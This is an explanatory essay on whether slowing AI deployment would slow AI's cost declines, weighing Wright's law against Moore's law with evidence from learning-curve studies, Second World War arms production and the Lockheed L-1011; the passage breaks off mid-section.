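# Would slowing AI deployment slow its cost declines? Wright's law, Moore's law and the evidence

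## The question and the two laws of falling cost

Many products get cheaper over time, and engineers and economists describe this with two simple rules. Under Wright's law, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Under Moore's law, generalized beyond computer chips, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however many units are made. The two rules give different forecasts when production slows, but nearly the same forecast when it grows at a steady rate, so past data seldom show which rule applies.

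The two laws matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, and governments and AI laboratories have reasons, mostly to do with safety, to slow its adoption. Would slower adoption also slow the fall in price? Under Wright's law it would, because experience would build up more slowly. Under Moore's law the price would keep falling on schedule, and people who had to wait would find AI cheaper when they got it.

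Supporters of subsidies for a young industry often argue that extra production will "push it down its learning curve" until it can compete, as *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes. Slowing AI deployment would be the reverse of that policy, so evidence on whether subsidies work is also evidence on whether slower deployment would slow AI's cost declines.

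### Cost, price and cumulative production

Unit cost is what it costs to make one unit of a product. Price is what the buyer pays, so it also includes the seller's margin or loss. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, whose price rarely exceeded even the cost of building one more plane. Lockheed lost several billion dollars on it, and its prices would have made the plane seem cheaper to build than it was. Researchers still use whichever figure they can get. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use one symbol for either and call it cost. With AI, outsiders mostly see prices.

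Cumulative production, written Z, is the total amount of a product made up to a given date, and it serves as a measure of experience. Unlike yearly output, Z can never fall, and it would stay constant if production stopped.

Both laws require a unit that stays the same over time, and units seldom quite do. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which covers 62 technologies, gives the transistor as an example. A transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades. The problem is worse with AI, because two models can answer the same question with very different skill. One remedy is to track the price at fixed capability, meaning the lowest price at which a model reaches a given score on a given test.

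### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a set of graphs in the *Journal of the Aeronautical Sciences*. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright put the cost of an airplane on the vertical axis and its place in the production sequence on the horizontal one. On ordinary scales the result was a curve that fell steeply and then flattened out. On logarithmic scales it was a straight line, which corresponds to this formula:

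c = c₀(Z/Z₀)^(−α)

Here c₀ is the unit cost at some starting date, Z₀ is cumulative production at that date, and c is the unit cost once cumulative production has reached Z. The Wright exponent α sets how steeply the cost falls. Each time Z doubles, the unit cost falls to 2^(−α) of its previous value, a saving of 1 − 2^(−α) that economists call the learning rate. If α is 0.32, then 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so each doubling cuts the unit cost by about 20%.

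Engineers also know 20% as the saving in labor that Wright's law gives for airplanes each time cumulative output doubles. In Hirschmann's (1964) example, the eighth plane took 80% as much work as the fourth, and the hundredth took 80% as much as the fiftieth. The same percentage saving required four more planes in the first case and fifty more in the second. A new product can therefore double its cumulative output several times in a few years, while a mature one may need decades to double it again.

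Learning rates vary widely between products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey in which the vast majority lie between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to α between roughly 0.07 and 0.7. For minerals and fossil fuels, α is mostly close to zero. Coal, for example, has not become much cheaper even though enormous amounts have been mined. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study, fits the formula to space launch and finds that each 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent to space goes with a 0.34% fall in the launch cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling. That figure covers a whole industry over decades, including new generations of rockets, whereas Wright studied successive copies of particular airplanes, so it is not obvious that the same formula should fit both.

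Wright did not present his result as a law of learning either. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright avoided the term "learning curve", and that only one of his three explanations, that workers get better at their jobs, is unambiguously about an organization learning. The other two are that a long production run spreads machine setup time over more planes, and that it justifies tooling that lets less skilled people do the work. Those savings could just as well be economies of scale, which depend on how much a factory makes now, not on how much it has ever made.

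A slowdown would affect savings from scale and savings from experience differently. Savings from scale disappear as soon as output drops and return when it recovers. Under Wright's law, experience accumulates without loss, so a producer that stops and later resumes should do so at the cost it had reached. However, Benkard found that Lockheed's experience faded over time, probably because trained workers left.

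Wright had little evidence, given how heavily others later relied on it. According to Mishina, one of his two cases covered fewer than 150 planes and the other fewer than 40. By 1968 the Boston Consulting Group was promoting an "experience curve" on which all costs fall by 20 to 30% with each doubling of cumulative production, without limit. Thompson accepts that unit cost falls as cumulative production rises in a great many industries, but he finds the inference that organizations learn simply by producing poorly supported.

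### Moore's law in its general form

In its familiar version Moore's law is about chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. That popular short form leaves cost out, although smaller transistors also made computation cheaper. Farmer and Lafond describe how other researchers then looked for the same steady improvement elsewhere and found it in many products that have nothing to do with computing, mostly at much slower rates. Written for cost, the general form is:

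c = c₀e^(−mt)

Here t is the number of years since the starting date and m is the yearly rate of decline. If m is 0.22, then e^(−0.22) is about 0.80, and the cost falls by about 20% a year.

This formula does not include production. Nagy and colleagues take the law to mean that progress is "inexorable" and depends on time rather than on things people can control, such as research. The passage of time alone does not make anything cheaper, so time must stand in for other causes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer mention knowledge from other industries and general improvement in a country's economic institutions. Mishina suggests the name "learning by thinking", in contrast to learning by doing.

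So policy could still affect the cost of a technology that follows Moore's law. Restricting the technology's use would not affect its cost, but stopping the research behind the time trend might greatly slow the decline.

### A law with both parts

A technology can also get cheaper partly through production and partly through time. The economist William Nordhaus combined the two laws, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer work with his combination. In logarithms, this mixed law is:

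ln c = k − α ln Z − mt

The constant k sets the starting level. The time trend m now covers only the part of the yearly decline that would happen even if production stopped. Setting m to zero gives Wright's law, and setting α to zero gives Moore's law.

Suppose that cumulative production grows at a rate g, so that ln Z rises by g each year. Then ln c falls by αg + m each year, and production accounts for this fraction of the fall:

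w = αg/(αg + m)

Call w the production share. It is 1 under pure Wright's law and 0 under pure Moore's law.

In a hypothetical example, α is 0.32, so the cost falls 20% with each doubling, and m is 0.22, so it falls another 20% with each passing year.

| Cumulative production | Fall in unit cost per year | Production share (w) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every year | 36% | 1/2 |
| Doubles every two years | 28% | 1/3 |
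| Stands still | 20% | 0 |

In the top row, the cost falls each year to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its previous level, a 36% decline. If production stopped, the cost would still fall by 20% a year. The table also shows that w depends on how fast production is growing, so it is not a fixed property of a technology. A share from a period of explosive growth will be too high for a period of slower growth, even if α and m have not changed.

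### Kinds of slowdown

"Slowing AI" can mean several things, and they do not all affect cumulative production, Z, in the same way. Deployment means making a trained AI model available for use, as distinct from developing the next one. A deployment pause could stop new releases or stop use. If only new releases stop, people keep using the models they already have, and Z keeps growing, perhaps nearly as fast as before. If use stops, Z stops growing. A development pause stops the training of stronger models but need not affect the use of existing ones.

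Staged release is milder. A laboratory gives a model to a few users first and then widens access in steps, so much of the use is only delayed. Slower growth in use has no set schedule. Licensing rules, for instance, could keep each year's use below what it would otherwise be for as long as the rules last. Even a strict cap that held yearly use at its present level would not be a pause, because Z would keep rising by the same amount each year. Each doubling of Z would, however, take longer than the one before.

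### The argument in four premises

The claim that holding back AI would hold back its progress rests on four premises:

1. AI's cost falls as its cumulative production grows.
2. Production causes the fall.
3. The proposed slowdown would cut the kind of production that matters.
4. Cheaper AI brings more capable AI.

The claim about cost needs premises 1 to 3. The claim about capability needs all four.

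Premise 1 requires only a correlation. Almost anything that gets steadily cheaper while people make more of it will meet that requirement. But Our World in Data's *Learning curves* lists bicycles, refrigerators and coal power plants as products whose prices do not fall exponentially as the world makes more of them. If AI turned out to be like them, there would be no experience curve for a slowdown to interrupt, and the argument would fail.

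Causation is harder to establish. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, asks readers to suppose that solar panels get 20% cheaper every two years regardless of how many are made. Falling prices would still attract buyers and increase production, so the data could still look like Wright's law. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that estimates of learning are generally too high because learning is so hard to separate from outside technical progress. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, find that Moore's law forecasts as well as Wright's law under business as usual, but they regard Wright's law as a guide to policy only if experience causes costs to fall. If it does not, w is zero, and restrictions on use delay the benefits of AI without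 changing its price path.

Even if production does drive the cost down, restrictions would slow the decline only if they reduced the production that builds useful experience. That experience could come from AI companies training models, running them for customers or using them internally, or from other firms making the chips. If most of it comes from making chips or training models, a ban on public release might barely affect it. A restriction in one country might also leave use elsewhere free to grow.

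The mixed law gives a way to put premises 2 and 3 together. If a slowdown lowers the growth rate of the relevant cumulative production from g to g′, and leaves α and m alone, the yearly decline in ln c shrinks by this fraction:

w × (1 − g′/g)

If the production share is one half, halving the growth rate removes a quarter of the yearly cost decline. If restrictions cut growth by only a tenth, they remove a twentieth. The effect is small whenever the production share or the cut in growth is small, so someone can accept Wright's law in full and still expect a particular policy to have little effect on the decline.

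Lafond and colleagues, however, cite research by Sinclair and others in which past production matters because it raises expectations of future production, which increases the incentive to invest in research. If AI works like that, announcing a long slowdown could reduce research spending before use falls. A short pause with a known end date might have little effect.

Premise 4 concerns frontier capability, meaning what the strongest existing models can do at any price. Cheaper AI might advance the frontier, for example by letting laboratories run more experiments on the same budget. But the frontier may move for other reasons, with falling prices only spreading its results to more people. In that case, a slowdown in use would leave AI more expensive than it would have been, while the strongest models kept improving at the same pace. The premise is not needed by someone who worries about what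 users will have to pay, but it is needed by someone who hopes that slower deployment will buy time before much stronger systems arrive, unless use also improves capability in some way other than by lowering costs.

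## Why steady growth hides which law is at work

The second premise, that production causes the fall in cost, is hard to check because production usually rises over time. When a product's output grows at a steady rate, its cumulative output grows by the same percentage each year.

### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws become equivalent when production grows exponentially, as Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* recounts. Suppose that the cost of a product follows Moore's law exactly and that production has no effect on it:

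c = c₀e^(−mt)

Suppose also that cumulative production grows at a constant rate g:

Z = Z₀e^(gt)

Taking logarithms of the second equation and solving for time gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Putting this in place of t in the first equation gives:

c = c₀(Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. On logarithmic scales, cost plotted against cumulative production makes a straight line, even though production is assumed to have no effect on cost.

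If a product's cost falls by 20% a year and its cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its previous level over each doubling, so an analyst would report a learning rate of 36%. If production doubled every year and the cost still fell by 20% a year, the analyst would report a learning rate of 20%.

The derivation also works in reverse. If Wright's law holds and Z grows at rate g, the cost falls at the steady rate αg, which looks like Moore's law. Under the mixed law, the exponent on the graph is α + m/g. Every pair of α and m with the same αg + m fits the record equally well. The production share w is the true α divided by the exponent on the graph, so nobody can work out w from the graph alone.

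Real products come close to this pattern. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the cost of a transistor fell at a rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582. These rates, like the others in this section, are logarithmic, so 0.10 means roughly 10% a year. Dividing the rate of cost decline by the rate of production growth gives 0.86, and fitting Wright's law directly gives an exponent of 0.85. For beer, the ratio is 0.25 and the fitted exponent is 0.24.

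Slow production growth can make a learning rate very high, as it does for milk. Using a measure of performance in place of cost, Lafond and colleagues find an improvement of 2% a year and an exponent of 2.59, which is a learning rate of 83%. Cumulative milk production grew by only 0.7% a year, so it takes about a century to double, and the learning rate includes all the improvement over that century. The high rate is therefore weak evidence that dairy farmers learn four times as fast as aircraft makers. Part of the slow growth comes from Lafond and colleagues' correction for milk produced before their records began.

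### A contest between six formulas

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on data from their 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 years of records, to find the best one. The first two were Moore's law and Wright's law. The third was Wright's law with a one-year delay, and the fourth was a formula by Goddard in which cost depends only on current yearly output, so that all savings come from scale. The last two each had an extra variable. One, by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, combined yearly and cumulative production, and the other was Nordhaus's mixed law.

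Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting, a form of backtesting. For each of many past years, they fitted each formula to the data available before that year and forecast costs in later years, which they already knew. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of double the actual cost counted the same for beer as for transistors.

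Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was clearly worse over short horizons. Over long horizons, errors grew faster under Moore's law than under Wright's, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Nagy and colleagues removed the mixed law from the comparison because it fitted past data well but produced large, erratic forecast errors. For the question of a slowdown, this failure matters more than how the other laws ranked, because only the mixed law could have separated the effect of production from the effect of time. When ln Z and t rise almost in step, the split between the two effects is close to arbitrary, because a few unusual years can push the estimate of α far up and the estimate of m far down, or the reverse, with hardly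 any change in how well the formula fits.

Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's derivation assumes. "You wouldn't necessarily expect that," Jessika Trancik, one of the four researchers, told Scientific American. When the team measured the cost trend, the production trend and the Wright exponent separately for each product, the exponent was very close to the ratio of the other two. That would be so whichever law was true, so the match doesn't favor either one. Nagy and colleagues write that their database has too few examples of non-exponential production growth to tell the laws apart.

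### Why booms and slumps do not help much

Recessions and booms do little to separate the two laws, because Wright's law depends on cumulative production, which is much smoother than yearly output. Suppose manufacturers have made 100 million units of a product and would normally make another 10 million this year. If a recession halves this year's output, the total reaches 105 million instead of 110 million, a shortfall of 4.5%. With α at 0.32, this raises the unit cost by about 1.5%. For most of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied, costs typically strayed from their trend by at least three times that much in a single year, so the recession's effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

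Lafond and colleagues also derived a formula for this smoothing. Let σ_Q be the volatility of production, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly growth rate, and let σ_Z be the same measure for cumulative production. If production follows a random walk with average growth g, then approximately:

σ_Z² = σ_Q² × tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) lies between 0 and 1 here, so cumulative production is always less volatile than production. At a growth rate of 0.10, σ_Z is about 22% of σ_Q. For black-and-white televisions, the volatility of production was 0.37 and that of cumulative production was 0.09, close to the 0.08 that the formula gives. The smoothing is weaker for fast-growing products because recent output makes up more of the total. If output doubles every year, σ_Z is about 58% of σ_Q, and a sudden change in production is more likely to show up in the cost.

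They then tested Wright's law against Moore's law. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in experience, estimated both laws from six-year periods, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law had an advantage because its forecasts used the true later figures for cumulative production, while Moore's law forecasts used only past costs. Even so, it did only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law overestimated a future cost, the other usually overestimated it by a similar amount.

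Lafond and colleagues show that even if Wright's law is correct, it forecasts much better than Moore's law only when the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a great deal, so this near tie is not evidence against Wright's law. Their choice of products also made a tie more likely. They started from technologies that had clearly improved, and they left out electric ranges, whose production had not grown, because their correction for early output did not work without growth. A product that gets cheaper while its yearly output stays constant would be a useful test, since its cumulative production grows by a smaller percentage each year.

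Others have looked for such exceptions. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve a lot before anyone has produced much. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes a related finding by Magee and colleagues that performance kept improving exponentially in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Both findings favor Moore's law, but the second is weaker evidence because patents measure inventive effort, and a field can produce far more goods without filing more patents.

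A break in the cost trend can't show which law is at work if the product has changed. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found that the cost of building an American coal plant fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990. Neither law can explain the rise, because Moore's law predicts that costs fall as time passes and Wright's law predicts that they fall as cumulative production grows. The rise was at least partly due to pollution controls, which made the coal plant a different product.

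### When falling prices raise production

The discussion so far has assumed that production grows for reasons unrelated to cost. In most markets, it also grows because the product gets cheaper. Economists call this reverse causation, and Nordhaus built a simple model of it that shows how misleading it can be.

In the model, price and cost fall together at a rate p. Part of the decline comes from learning, and the rest, m, has other causes:

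p = αg + m

Buyers respond to the price. The demand elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales also grow at a rate z for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising incomes and population:

g = εp + z

Each equation contains the unknown from the other. Solving them together gives p = (m + αz)/(1 − εα) and g = (εm + z)/(1 − εα). An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find an exponent equal to p divided by g:

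apparent exponent = (m + αz)/(εm + z)

Now suppose that there is no learning, so α is zero. Let the cost fall by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, let demand grow by 10% a year for reasons other than price, and let ε be 1. The falling price adds 10 percentage points to sales growth, bringing it to 20% a year. The apparent exponent is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, even though the true one is zero. An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to a learning rate of 29%, which is higher than the classic figure for airplanes.

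Nordhaus's own examples are milder. With an outside decline of 1% a year, other demand growth of 4% and ε at 1, an industry with no learning has an apparent exponent of 0.2. If the true exponent is 0.25, the apparent one is 0.4, so a learning rate of 16% looks like 24%. In this model, the apparent exponent exceeds the true one by m/g, the same term that Sahal's identity adds to the exponent under the mixed law. The error is always upward when m and z are positive and growth is steady, because steady growth requires εα to be below 1.

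The error would occur even if buyers ignored prices completely. In the example with no learning, the apparent exponent would then be 1 instead of 0.5. But price-sensitive buyers make uneven growth less useful as a test. Suppose an invention in another industry suddenly halves the cost of a product, and sales surge in response. Production has departed from its steady trend, as the test requires, but cost and production have changed together, so the graph can still resemble Wright's law.

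In the extreme case, there is no learning and sales grow only because the price falls. The apparent exponent is then 1/ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. If ε is 3, the analyst finds a learning rate of 21%, but this measures how buyers react to prices. Measuring how production affects cost requires data in which production changed for some reason other than cost.

Nordhaus used American data to test how stable such estimates are. For the whole non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007, a time trend alone gave productivity growth of about 1% a year, and cumulative output alone gave a learning exponent of 0.28. With both in the same equation, the exponent rose to 2.15. The two simpler estimates together imply that cumulative output grew by a little under 4% a year, so an exponent of 2.15 would by itself raise productivity by about 8% a year. The time trend would then have to cancel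 about 7 points of that, as if most of the gains from learning were lost. The same instability made the mixed law's forecasts poor in the tests by Nagy and colleagues.

He also estimated learning exponents for 34 industries. When he assumed no outside progress, only four had an exponent between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. When he added a time trend, the new exponents were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (r = 0.009).

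Whole industries are very different from the airplanes Wright studied, and better estimates may be possible for a single well-defined product. Nordhaus also defines outside progress broadly, as everything except learning, so it includes research within the industry and economies of scale. If restrictions on a product reduced its output, some savings from scale would disappear, and research might shrink along with sales. An exponent that overstates learning may therefore overstate the effect of a slowdown by less. Nordhaus's criticism is still serious, because his m also includes inventions and outside knowledge, which would mostly continue during a slowdown. A forecast that credits their effect to production would exaggerate how much a slowdown would reduce cost declines.

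### Forecasting is easier than predicting the effect of a policy

Someone who only wants to know next year's cost does not need to solve any of this. As long as growth continues at its old rate, every split between production and time gives the same forecast. Someone who plans to change the growth rate does need the split. Suppose that cumulative production has been growing at a rate of 0.40 a year and the cost has been falling at 0.20. Here are three explanations that fit this history perfectly:

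| Cause of the decline | α | m | Yearly decline if growth stays at 0.40 | Yearly decline if growth drops to 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Half production, half time | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Time only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After ten years of the slower growth, the cost would be 37% of its starting level in the first case, 22% in the second and 14% in the third. Another thirty years of steady growth before the slowdown would not have helped anyone choose between the three cases, because the extra data would only have made the estimate of the total decline, 0.20, more precise, without indicating how to divide it.

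A law's success at forecasting AI prices during a boom would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of restricting AI. An analyst could use Wright's law to predict AI prices correctly for years and still be completely wrong about what happens to them when a government restricts AI's use.

Growth also slows without any policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write that successful technologies usually grow exponentially for a long time, often decades, before the market fills up. The two laws' forecasts then diverge, though the difference can be modest. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) expect solar electricity in 2050 to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower growth, a gap they consider small compared with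 the uncertainty in either forecast. They call the best forecasting method an open question, and add that using Wright's law has become standard but there are "strong dissenters in favor of Moore's law".

### Why some researchers still prefer Wright's law

Way and colleagues know that the two laws have similar forecasting records, but they prefer to use Wright's law because it fits the intuition that "exerting greater effort induces greater effects". They see cumulative production as a proxy for the direct causes of falling costs, such as research and the general level of effort, rather than as a direct cause itself. It is also much easier to measure than those causes.

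McNerney and colleagues mention a similar interpretation, in which high cumulative production shows that a product can make money, and the prospect of profit attracts people to improve it. Nagy and colleagues expect Wright's law to do better in the long run for a statistical reason. Over long periods, information technologies have improved at an accelerating rate, which does not fit the constant rate of Moore's law. Wright's law could fit this pattern if production also accelerated, although growing research budgets could produce the same pattern.

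The argument from effort is a convincing reason to doubt that progress is automatic, but a much weaker reason to expect that cutting production would cut progress. In ordinary times, an industry that sells more also spends more on research, so production is a fair measure of research effort, but it might not be under a restriction. If a government limited public use of an AI model while the laboratory's investors kept paying for research, cumulative use would grow more slowly and effort might hardly change. If the laboratory depended on revenue from users, the same limit could reduce its research budget, and Wright's law might then predict the effect on costs roughly correctly even if nobody learned anything from the use itself.

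For many purposes, the choice between the two laws makes little difference. Way and colleagues repeated their analysis of the energy transition with Moore's law and reached similar overall conclusions. The 2026 paper by Baumgärtner and Doyne Farmer, who also worked on that study, uses Moore's law in its main forecasts for simplicity and leaves Wright's law to an appendix. The choice does matter in some cases, including a slowdown. Telling the laws apart requires evidence from times when production rose or fell for reasons unrelated to cost, as weapons production did under government orders during the Second World War.

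## What wartime output and halted production lines show

American arms production in the Second World War is a good test of the two laws because it rose enormously with the fighting, leveled off in 1943 and 1944, and fell in 1945. Production lines that slowed or stopped provide a different test, of whether a producer keeps the savings it has already made.

### Orders that followed the war

In September 1939 the US Army had fewer than 190,000 soldiers, but American factories went on to make about two-thirds of all the military equipment produced by both sides in World War II. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond and colleagues treat this expansion of production as a natural experiment, in which outside events change one factor much as an experimenter would.

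Their case depends on the military having cared little about cost. In 1940 the official criteria for placing contracts still included price. By March 1942 the War Production Board, which oversaw arms production, used only three criteria: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. An official review in 1943 remarked that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Cost still had some influence. A firm that performed well could hope for more orders, and the military may have preferred the cheaper of two similar planes. But the military also needed ships, tanks and ammunition, and most factories were already working near their limits.

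Ford's M-20 armored car shows how uneven production can help identify why costs fall. Ford started making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling. If the savings had come only from scale, they should have shrunk when output did. Experience and time remain as explanations, but their effects can hardly be separated using a single product because both kept increasing. Lafond and colleagues therefore combined data on hundreds of products whose experience grew at different speeds.

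### The data and the estimates

They assembled three sets of data. The first gives monthly labor hours per unit for 152 production series, of which 124 are for aircraft and the rest for ships and Ford's products. The second gives the unit costs of 523 military products at an early and a late date, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third gives monthly price indices for contracts with the branches of the War Department.

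For the unit costs and contract prices, the researchers also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. They credited each aircraft model with prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime output, because American factories had built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter with a production run of 680, they added 136 planes.

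They then fitted the mixed law to changes in cost:

Δ ln c = −m − α Δ ln Z

Here Δ means the change from one month to the next, and m is a monthly rate. α captures any tendency for costs to fall faster when experience grew faster, and m captures any decline that occurred regardless of how fast experience grew. The handbook has only two dates per product, so the estimate for those 523 products uses the total change between the dates and the number of months between them.

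| Data | Fall in cost per month | Growth in experience per month | α | Learning rate | m per month | Production share (w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor hours, mostly aircraft | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 46% |

In the published version of the study, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". They found little sign of savings from scale, because monthly output had almost no effect once they allowed for experience and time.

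The wartime data are much better evidence that production lowers costs than any peacetime graph. They also suggest that the usual learning rates are too high. Lafond and colleagues found the classic 20% saving per doubling of cumulative output when they compared levels of labor hours and left out a time trend. They found a 14% saving in the same data when they used monthly changes and included the trend.

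The even split is less useful as a general rule because the production share depends on how fast experience grows. In the labor data, experience grew by about 20% a month and the production share was two-thirds. With the same α and m, but growth of 3.5% a month as in the contract data, the share would have been about a quarter.

### How firm the split is

The wartime data reduce but don't remove the problem of experience and time rising together. Correlations between experience, output and time range from about 0.5 to 0.9, whereas those reported in an earlier study of the chemical industry were all above 0.9.

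The split between experience and time also changes with the method. In the labor data, fitting levels instead of monthly changes gives a time trend of only 0.4% a month, not statistically significant. Nearly all of the decline would then be due to experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) report other variations that attribute more of the decline to time in *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*. When they related labor hours to the previous month's experience, α fell by half and the time trend rose to 3.6% a month, more than half of the total decline. When they gave each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure.

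The guesses about prior experience matter less. If all of them were wrong by a factor of two, the contract results would not change fundamentally. The guesses would have to be 20 times too high for time to explain the whole decline in contract prices, and the researchers think a systematic error of more than a factor of five is highly unlikely.

I would put it this way: the evidence that both causes mattered is fairly good, and "half" is a rough midpoint.

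### What the time trend may contain

The time trend covers every steady saving that did not come from experience making the product, which may include savings from wartime research. Federal research grew very fast, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for it by product. If research lowered costs, they probably attributed some of its effect to experience and some to time. However, much military research aimed to make weapons better, not cheaper, and a better weapon can cost more to make.

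Factories may also have learned from one another. The researchers tested this by adding total war production to their equations. Its effect differed between data sets, while the estimates for each product's own experience hardly changed. The question remains open because total war production rose over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from a time trend. If shared learning did contribute, m measures the progress that would continue if production of one product stopped while the rest of the economy kept going. It would overstate the progress that would continue if a whole industry stopped.

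The result may not carry over well to products that keep changing. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs. Boeing froze the basic design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of the 6,981 it eventually made. Governments now want to lower the cost of many technologies that improve through a series of new designs, and experience with one design may help less with the next.

Price changes also differed widely between products. Prices rose for the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing that manufacturers had already made in huge quantities before the war. Lafond and colleagues left this branch out of their main estimate for contract prices. They advise governments to expect savings from extra demand only for products whose costs have fallen with experience.

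### Pressure on aircraft plants

The military's total demand for weapons may have had little to do with cost, but its choice of factories was related to cost. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied 61 aircraft plants that built 83 models and found that the plants with the most cumulative output in May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. A learning curve across these plants would therefore partly measure the government's skill at choosing productive plants. Most of the labor data that Lafond and colleagues used also come from individual aircraft plants, so the same problem could affect their highest estimate of learning.

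To get around this problem, Ilzetzki predicted demand for each plant's planes from how many planes of the same broad type, such as bombers or fighters, all other plants built that month. Military strategy determined the mix of types. In August 1943, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, which was beyond the range of their fighters. The loss strengthened the view that bombers needed fighter escorts. A decision to buy more fighters raised orders across fighter plants, whether or not a particular plant was becoming more efficient.

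Ilzetzki found that a 1% increase in demand raised output per hour worked by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants that had used their buildings and equipment most intensively at the start of the war gained about 60% more than the others. When he measured output against labor and capital together, their gain was twice as large. The less busy plants also improved, though even they were busy by peacetime standards.

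These gains took deliberate effort. Plants that had built aircraft almost by hand switched to assembly lines with interchangeable parts. Within six months of a rise in demand, the busiest plants moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers, while less busy plants did not increase outsourcing. Managers also tried to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", meaning that a factory with no spare capacity has to find a better way of working to meet new orders.

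Wright's law predicts the same saving from the next thousand planes whether the factory is half empty or overloaded. When Ilzetzki allowed for current output, the effect of cumulative output on productivity faded quickly, which is nearly the reverse of what Lafond and colleagues found. He does not think this refutes learning by doing, because current and cumulative output moved almost together in his data, and rapid forgetting could produce the same result. Mishina's study of Boeing's Seattle plant fits his account, since productivity there stopped growing when Boeing scaled back B-17 production. Lafond and colleagues reply that this finding does not generalize to their data.

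Wartime demand raised productivity, but it is less clear that accumulated experience was the reason. If the reason was pressure to meet that demand, lower demand would slow further improvement even at an experienced factory, though the factory would keep earlier improvements such as its assembly line.

### The Liberty ships

American shipyards built nearly 2,500 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, between the end of 1941 and the end of 1944. The labor needed per ship fell so far that the ships became a textbook case of learning by doing. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the decline to what workers and shipyards had learned from building the ships.

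Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected data on investment and ship quality from wartime records. His estimates of learning changed considerably when he included investment. A yard that buys better cranes needs fewer hours of labor per ship even if its workers have learned nothing. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the measured gain by building lower-quality ships, so some of the hours they saved were not a real improvement.

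The same problem could help explain why labor hours fell more than seven times as fast as costs in Lafond and colleagues' data. Aircraft makers, which dominate the labor data, were improving unusually quickly, but new machinery may also have replaced labor without lowering total cost as much. This is less of a concern for Ilzetzki's results, because he measured the floor space each plant used and allowed for its investment in equipment, and productivity still rose with demand by a similar amount.

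However, investment depends partly on demand. A large order can give a shipyard a reason to buy a crane it might not otherwise buy. Thompson's correction therefore reduces the share of the savings that came from learning by more than it reduces the share that depended on orders.

### When experience fades

The best-known evidence that a producer can lose experience comes from Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year. Benkard found that the 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labor, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose, even though cumulative production was still growing, and reached a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

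An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well, with a learning rate of 30%, but fits the whole series badly. Benkard replaced cumulative production with a measure of experience that fades:

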